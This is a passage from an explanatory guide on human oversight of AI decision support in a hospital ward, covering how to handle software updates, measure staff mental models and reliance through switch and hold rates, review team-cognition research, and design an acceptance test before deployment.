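| New version | The date, the changed inputs, the groups with new errors, and old errors that staff no longer need to correct | Both versions on the same recent cases, with extra cases from rare groups |
| Learning or switching models in use | At once, any change that alters a current decision; the rest in a regular summary | The current system against the version that staff trained on, at fixed intervals |
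| New inputs or surroundings | What changed and when, even if the software is the same | Recent cases with known outcomes, because older cases won't show the effect |
| Change in the people | The current instructions and the reasons for them, to everyone who joins or returns | How well staff do the work without the system |

When a system learns, it is important to compare it with the version staff trained on, because small changes add up. Each week's model may differ little from the last, but after a year the model may make quite different errors from those covered in training.

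A short notice about a change is enough if the new errors are few and easy to describe, and operators already check the cases where they occur. The hospital should retrain people before the release if new errors fall in cases they now accept unchecked, or if they have to give up a habit. For example, if a new version of the ward score allows for beta-blockers, nurses have to stop moving patients on these drugs up by hand. A notice that only announces better accuracy gives them no reason to stop, so they need practice on examples from before and after the change. If nobody can describe the new errors well enough to train people on them, the hospital should ask the supplier for a more compatible version.

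**Resetting trust** means treating the system's record as out of date until new checks support it. Old samples are weaker evidence about a changed system, but the hospital seldom has to discard all of them. If an update affects only patients with poor circulation, staff can check every such patient for a while and check the rest as often as before. If the supplier has replaced the whole model, or nobody can establish what changed, staff should check all groups more often until the new version has its own record. If the person's skill has declined but the system has not changed, the hospital should lower its estimate of how many errors her checks catch.

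Some updates, such as one that closes a security hole, can't wait for all this. The hospital can install such an update at once, tell staff that nobody has tested it on their patients, and increase the checks starting with the first shift. It should keep the old version available and tell staff if it switches back.

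## Measuring whether understanding is accurate and trust is calibrated

A hospital that retrains its nurses after an update still has to check whether the training worked. Nobody can see a mental model directly, so testers have to infer it from what people say or do.

### Six ways to draw out a mental model

Researchers call this inference "elicitation". In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews and colleagues describe the main methods and point out that each is open to bias. The table applies these methods to the ward software.

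| Method | On the ward | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A researcher watches a shift and infers why the nurse checks some patients and not others | The observer's own expectations, and the effect of being there |
| Interview | The nurse explains how she thinks the software ranks patients | She may not know her own reasons, and a question can suggest its answer |
| Questionnaire | Every nurse answers the same fixed questions | Answers are easy to compare but cover only the beliefs that the questions mention |
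| Concept map | The nurse rates how closely pairs of ideas are related, or draws the links herself | Whoever chooses the ideas limits what the map can show |
| Behaviour logs | A computer records which charts she opens, in what order and for how long | Workload, stress and tiredness also change what she does |
| Pausing a simulation | A trainer freezes a simulated shift and asks what is happening and what will happen next | Attention and memory affect the answers as much as understanding does |

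Researchers can use behaviour logs to study people's mental models without asking them to explain their thinking. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game with an AI can add to what they consciously report about their mental models. In a Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) used people's mouse clicks and choices in a disaster-relief game to infer which information they based their decisions on. Walsh acknowledges that the information people look up may not show how they use it.

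Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique is the best-known method of pausing a simulation to ask questions. The questions are about the current situation, so if the nurse can't say whether the software is using bed 4's oxygen reading, she may misunderstand the software or not have looked. The trainer can find out which by asking her what the software generally does when a signal is weak.

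*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI. Researchers chose their methods based more on the kind of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Sanchez and colleagues add that the methods rest on different assumptions, which makes results hard to compare. A hospital that wants to know whether training has improved its nurses' understanding of an AI system should therefore use the same method before and after the training.

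With all six methods, testers find only what they think to look for. A questionnaire based on the Boeing 737's manual would not have included a question about which altimeter the autothrottle used. Questions can also change the mental model they are supposed to measure. Asking how trustworthy an AI is may make an operator more sceptical, and asking about the oxygen clip tells her that the clip matters. It is safer to record behaviour first, then ask open questions, and leave specific ones until last.

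### Asking for predictions

Operators' ratings of their own understanding are quick to collect but are poor evidence that it is accurate. A high rating may reflect confidence or a recent run of good results. Many people who thought their thermostat worked like a tap would presumably have said they understood it.

A prediction is a better test of understanding because it can turn out wrong. According to Andrews and colleagues, most researchers agree that mental models are best measured by the expectations they produce, because those expectations are what should improve performance.

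The test needs a suitable mix of correct and incorrect rankings. Suppose nurses have to predict whether the software will rank each patient correctly. If it ranks 98% of patients correctly, a nurse who always predicts a correct ranking will score 98% without knowing anything about the software's errors. If the trainer chooses cases so that half the rankings are wrong, the same strategy will score 50%. Scoring predictions separately for correct and incorrect rankings also helps, because a nurse who catches every error may distrust every ranking.

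People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact help expose this. With the support form of the software, the trainer might show the nurse a patient's record, add a beta-blocker to it and ask whether the score will change. It won't, because drugs are not an input to the score. A nurse who expects it to fall has noticed that patients on beta-blockers rank too low but has misunderstood why.

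### Similarity, accuracy and who knows what

Andrews and colleagues list six ways to score team members' answers to a set of questions. Most come from work that Nancy Cooke and others published in 2000.

Suppose the nurse answers ten yes-or-no questions, and an engineer reads the adaptive ward software's answers to the same questions from its records. Six questions are about the nurse's own work and four are about other people's. Nine of her answers match the software's, but only five of her ten answers are true.

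The nurse thinks the software is using the oxygen reading for bed 4, but the software's log correctly shows that it is not. The nurse and the software also share four wrong answers. Both name the wrong patient for bed 12, an on-call doctor who has gone home, and an on-duty technician who no longer works nights, and both give an outdated rule for who answers a missed page.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
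|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How many answers do the nurse and the software share? | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy | How many answers are true? | Nurse 5 of 10, software 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy within one's role | How many of the questions about her own work does the nurse get right? | 4 of 6 |
| Accuracy about others' roles | How many of the questions about other people's work does she get right? | 1 of 4 |
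| Distribution of knowledge | How many of the facts does at least one of them have right? | 6 of 10 |
| Perceived mutual understanding | How far does she believe that she and the software see the ward in the same way? | Her own rating, perhaps 6 out of 7 |

Five out of ten is no better than the nurse could expect from guessing, yet a hospital that measured only similarity would see a score of 90% and be satisfied. Tonight the software will page a doctor who has gone home. The four false answers they share are the most dangerous because, as in Anthropic's security tests, nothing prompts anyone to check them. The disagreement about bed 4 is less worrying, provided the nurse notices it, because she would then check the sensor.

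Similar mental models are enough for pure conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. For everything else, the tester needs a standard for judging accuracy. This can be how the system actually works, which may be hard to establish, or a trained expert's answers, which may repeat other people's errors if they all learned from the same faulty manual.

The nurse needs to know whom to call, even if she can't answer every question about other people's work. In research that Cooke and others published in 1998, team members often learned more about each other's roles over time, and teams where this happened tended to perform better. Cooke has also argued for having a team agree on one set of answers, so that personalities and leadership affect the result as they do at work. According to Andrews and colleagues, very few researchers have tried this.

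### Two measures of reliance

An operator may understand a system well and still rely on it badly. To measure reliance, the tester asks her for an answer, shows her the system's advice, and lets her answer again. The informative cases are those in which either her first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both.

- **Switch rate:** when she was wrong and the advice was right, how often did she switch to the right answer?
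- **Hold rate:** when she was right and the advice was wrong, how often did she keep her answer?

A low switch rate is a sign of underreliance, and a low hold rate is a sign of overreliance. Suppose an operator switched in 28 of 40 cases, a switch rate of 70%, and held in 9 of 20, a hold rate of 45%. She took most of the good advice, but her main problem is overreliance, because she gave up a correct answer in 11 of the 20 cases where the advice was bad.

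It helps to compare her with some simple policies for the same 60 cases, assuming that every answer is either yes or no.

| Policy | Right answers out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Never follow the advice | 20 |
| Follow 65% of the advice at random | 33 |
| This operator, who followed 39 of 60 pieces of advice, or 65% | 37 |
| Always follow the advice | 40 |

The advice helped her, since she gained 28 right answers and lost 11. She also did a little better than someone who followed the same amount of advice without judging it. But she would have done better still by accepting all the advice.

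The two rates together show whether she can tell good advice from bad. If she followed the same share of good and bad advice, her switch rate would equal that share and her hold rate would equal the rest, so the two would add up to 100%. Hers add up to 115%, which suggests she can tell them apart to some extent, but with so few cases the extra 15 points could easily be luck. The hold rate is particularly uncertain, because with 9 out of 20 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 68%.

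These measures only work on cases with known answers. They also require the operator to commit to a judgment before she sees the advice, which in itself reduces overreliance. Nurses may therefore stick to their own judgment more in the test than on a busy night when they see the ranking first.

### Why trust questionnaires can disagree with behaviour

A questionnaire would be easier to run, but what people say about trust may not match how they use a system. In Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022), 90 people rated their faith in people and in technology. They then decided whether to land a probe on Mars, saw an AI's decision and decided again. Their ratings predicted neither how often they agreed with the AI nor how often they changed their minds to match it. However, the ratings concerned technology in general, so this is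 weak evidence about trust in a particular system.

The way people use rating scales is another problem. Walsh asked 32 people to judge how well an AI had placed emergency supplies on a map, given a list of criteria. They were good at identifying which criteria the AI had failed to meet, except for a minor one that many seem to have ignored. But their overall ratings were too low when the AI met few of the criteria and too high when it met most. A trust score can therefore be poorly calibrated even when the person knows what went wrong.

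Behaviour also depends on more than trust. A nurse who distrusts the ranking may follow it because she has only ten minutes for thirty patients, or because hospital rules require it. Another who trusts it may still check every patient because she is new and wants to learn. Questionnaires also usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while each decision concerns one patient.

Questionnaires are still worth using alongside measures of reliance. If nurses report little trust in the ranking but follow it anyway, something other than trust is influencing their decisions, and the hospital can ask them what it is.

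### Evidence from human teams

Measuring understanding is worthwhile only if better understanding leads to better results. The most realistic evidence comes from Lim and Klein's study of 71 Singapore army teams, in which soldiers rated how closely statements about their work were related. Fourteen statements covered tasks and equipment, which made 91 pairs, and another 14 covered teamwork. A program called Pathfinder turned each set of ratings into a network linking the statements the soldier considered most closely related.

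The similarity of two networks was the share of links they had in common. If two soldiers' networks contained 20 different links in total and 4 appeared in both, the similarity was 0.20, the average in the study. Lim and Klein measured accuracy by comparing each soldier's network with the averaged ratings of three experienced captains.

| Measure | Correlation with performance, taskwork | Correlation with performance, teamwork |
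|---|---|---|
| Similarity to teammates | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy against experts | 0.42 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that accuracy accounted for about 18% of the variation in performance, and 0.29 means about 8%. For taskwork, similarity had the stronger link to performance when Lim and Klein allowed for differences between battalions and considered both measures together, although accuracy looks more important without these adjustments. They also expected similarity to help most when the shared models were accurate. They found no sign of this, but with 71 teams they could easily have missed it.

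*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of human teams. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.38. Team cognition is broader than shared mental models because it also includes knowing which teammate knows what. The correlation was 0.30 for similarity alone and 0.34 for accuracy. Teamwork behaviour and team spirit explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%.

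The link calls for some caution because it was stronger when people rated a team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used objective measures (0.31). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this difference, partly because raters may give credit for signs of good understanding. The correlation was also lower for action teams (0.25), such as military crews, which have little time to talk, than for decision-making teams (0.40) or project teams (0.52). They had expected it to be highest for action teams.

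How researchers measured understanding also mattered. In a companion analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) found that how people organised their knowledge predicted how well they worked together, while both its organisation and its content predicted performance.

Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, updated the main analysis with newer studies and found that its general conclusions still held, with one exception. In 2010, knowing who knows what had predicted performance better than having similar or accurate models, but the update found the opposite. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a later meta-analysis, found that team cognition matters most when a team has little else to support its performance, such as good leadership or structure. If this also applies to hospitals, shared understanding should matter more on a thinly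 staffed night shift than on a well-run day shift.

The evidence for human teams is fairly good, though much of it is correlational. The effect is also moderate, so a team with excellent scores for understanding can still perform badly.

### Evidence from teams with AI

The evidence for teams that include AI is much thinner. Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no one had yet shown a quantitative link between any version of the human-AI shared mental model and better team performance. Some studies had not measured the person's model. In 2018, Hanna and Richards found a correlation between shared understanding and performance, but participants had rated their own shared understanding, and people may feel better understood just because their team is doing well.

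In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill counted 76 experiments on teams of people and autonomous agents. Only 6 measured shared mental models, while 70 measured performance and 24 measured trust. O'Neill also notes that the research took place in laboratories, with newly formed student teams and little at stake.

Walsh's dissertation provides some of the missing numbers. In its last experiment, 117 people played a disaster-relief game in which they placed supplies on a map with help from an AI. Walsh used the instructions to control what players believed. Some were given the correct scoring rules. Others were told that evacuated areas were worth 50 points, when choosing one actually lost them 25. Some of these misinformed players were also told, wrongly, that the AI had the same information as they did and was always right. The rest were told that it made mistakes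 and valued those areas differently.

On a scale of 0 to 100, players with false scoring rules but a correct picture of the AI scored about 13 points lower than fully informed players. Those who were wrong about both the rules and the AI scored about 22 points lower. The difference between these two groups suggests that knowing how the AI differs from you can make up for some of your own mistakes. The standard errors were about 5 points, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Players with the correct picture also got a strong hint, since they learned that the AI disagreed with them about the areas they were wrong about.

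Walsh also varied whether the AI took account of areas that the player could not use. When it did, scores were about 5 points higher, which could be chance, but players also looked up less information. In this game at least, correcting the person's model mattered more than giving the machine a model of the person.

Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025) reports a later experiment in which 80 people managed two AI agents that suggested where to place food and a generator after a storm. Half of the participants received an accurate description of how the agents erred, but this did not raise their scores. When the agents gave conflicting accounts of the same information, people without the description scored higher. They looked up more information and took longer, apparently because the conflict had made them more cautious. When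 the agents were consistent, the description made no difference to scores.

People with the description did improve significantly over the 12 tasks in the conflict condition, and they reported less mental effort. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the description at first gave them an "illusion of understanding". This is a warning to trainers that an accurate briefing can lead people to look less carefully.

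The description also made people agree with the agents more often, though they did not rate the agents any higher. Narayanan and Feigh conclude that it increased acceptance without causing overreliance, because people's reliance was no less appropriate than before. But they measured appropriateness by adding the cases where people accepted right suggestions to those where they rejected wrong ones. Each agent was right half the time, so the total would have stayed the same if people had accepted more right suggestions and equally many more wrong ones. Separate switch and hold rates would have shown whether this happened.

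In the Mars experiment, Srivastava and colleagues gave some participants background such as the weather at the landing site. Those participants' first decisions matched the AI's more often. But after seeing the AI's decision, people in every group agreed with it about 90% of the time, so the background did not significantly improve the final result. People without the background changed their minds more often, which the researchers describe as overreliance. However, the AI was always right, so every change to match it was a correction, and the experiment can't measure overreliance.

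These later studies show that a person's mental model of an AI can affect the team's results, for better or worse. They don't show that teams do better when the two models are more similar, because none of them compared the person's answers with the system's on the same list of questions. All three come from Karen Feigh's group at Georgia Tech, which also produced the 2022 review, and all used online volunteers in short games. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies and found little research on how such teams develop over the long term.

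### An acceptance test

Understanding is only moderately related to performance, so a hospital has to test both before it lets a team work with real patients. The Singapore army offers a precedent. It required teams that did badly in its assessment to train further and take it again.

For the ward software, the hospital could simulate a shift with the usual number of staff and interruptions, using records of past patients whose outcomes it knows. The table lists what to measure.

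| Measure | Baseline | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the team's errors | Current practice, nurses alone and the software alone | More harm than under current practice, overall or in a high-risk group |
| Predictions of where the software fails | Giving the same answer for every case | No better than the baseline after retraining |
| Facts each nurse needs for her own decisions | The installed software, as its engineers find it | A nurse on the rota is still wrong about a fact that could lead to serious harm |
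| Switch and hold rates | A total of 100% | A total not clearly above 100%, if the hospital counts on nurses to catch errors |
| Planted faults, including one that nobody has described | The catch rate that the safety plan assumes | A lower catch rate |
| Ranking patients by hand after the software fails | The time before delay would harm a patient | Nurses take longer than that |

The hospital should compare the team's errors with those of the software alone, as well as with current practice, because teams often do worse than their better member. If the software alone causes less harm than the team, the hospital should reconsider what it asks the nurses to do, but that result by itself does not justify removing them.

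The number of cases matters most for the hold rate. To estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital needs around 100 cases in which the nurse was right and the software was wrong. If the software errs on 2% of patients, finding even 100 errors of any kind would take about 5,000 randomly chosen patients, so the hospital should pick known errors from its records. But people spot errors more easily when errors are common, so a test full of them will overstate how well nurses catch errors in normal work. The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate in a separate, long, mostly uneventful session with a few planted faults.

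The organisation should set the limits before anyone sees the results, because once it has paid for a system it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also look at each nurse's results separately, since a good average can hide one nurse who accepts everything.

The response to a failure depends on which measure failed. If nurses can't predict the software's errors, the hospital can retrain them and test them again with new cases. If they predict the errors well but don't override them, they may lack time, authority or a usable display, which more training won't provide. If they pass every test of understanding but the team still causes more harm than current practice, the hospital should not deploy the software in that form. If the team does well but the nurses understand little, the hospital might still deploy the software, but only with safeguards that don't depend on the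 nurses and a new test whenever the software changes.
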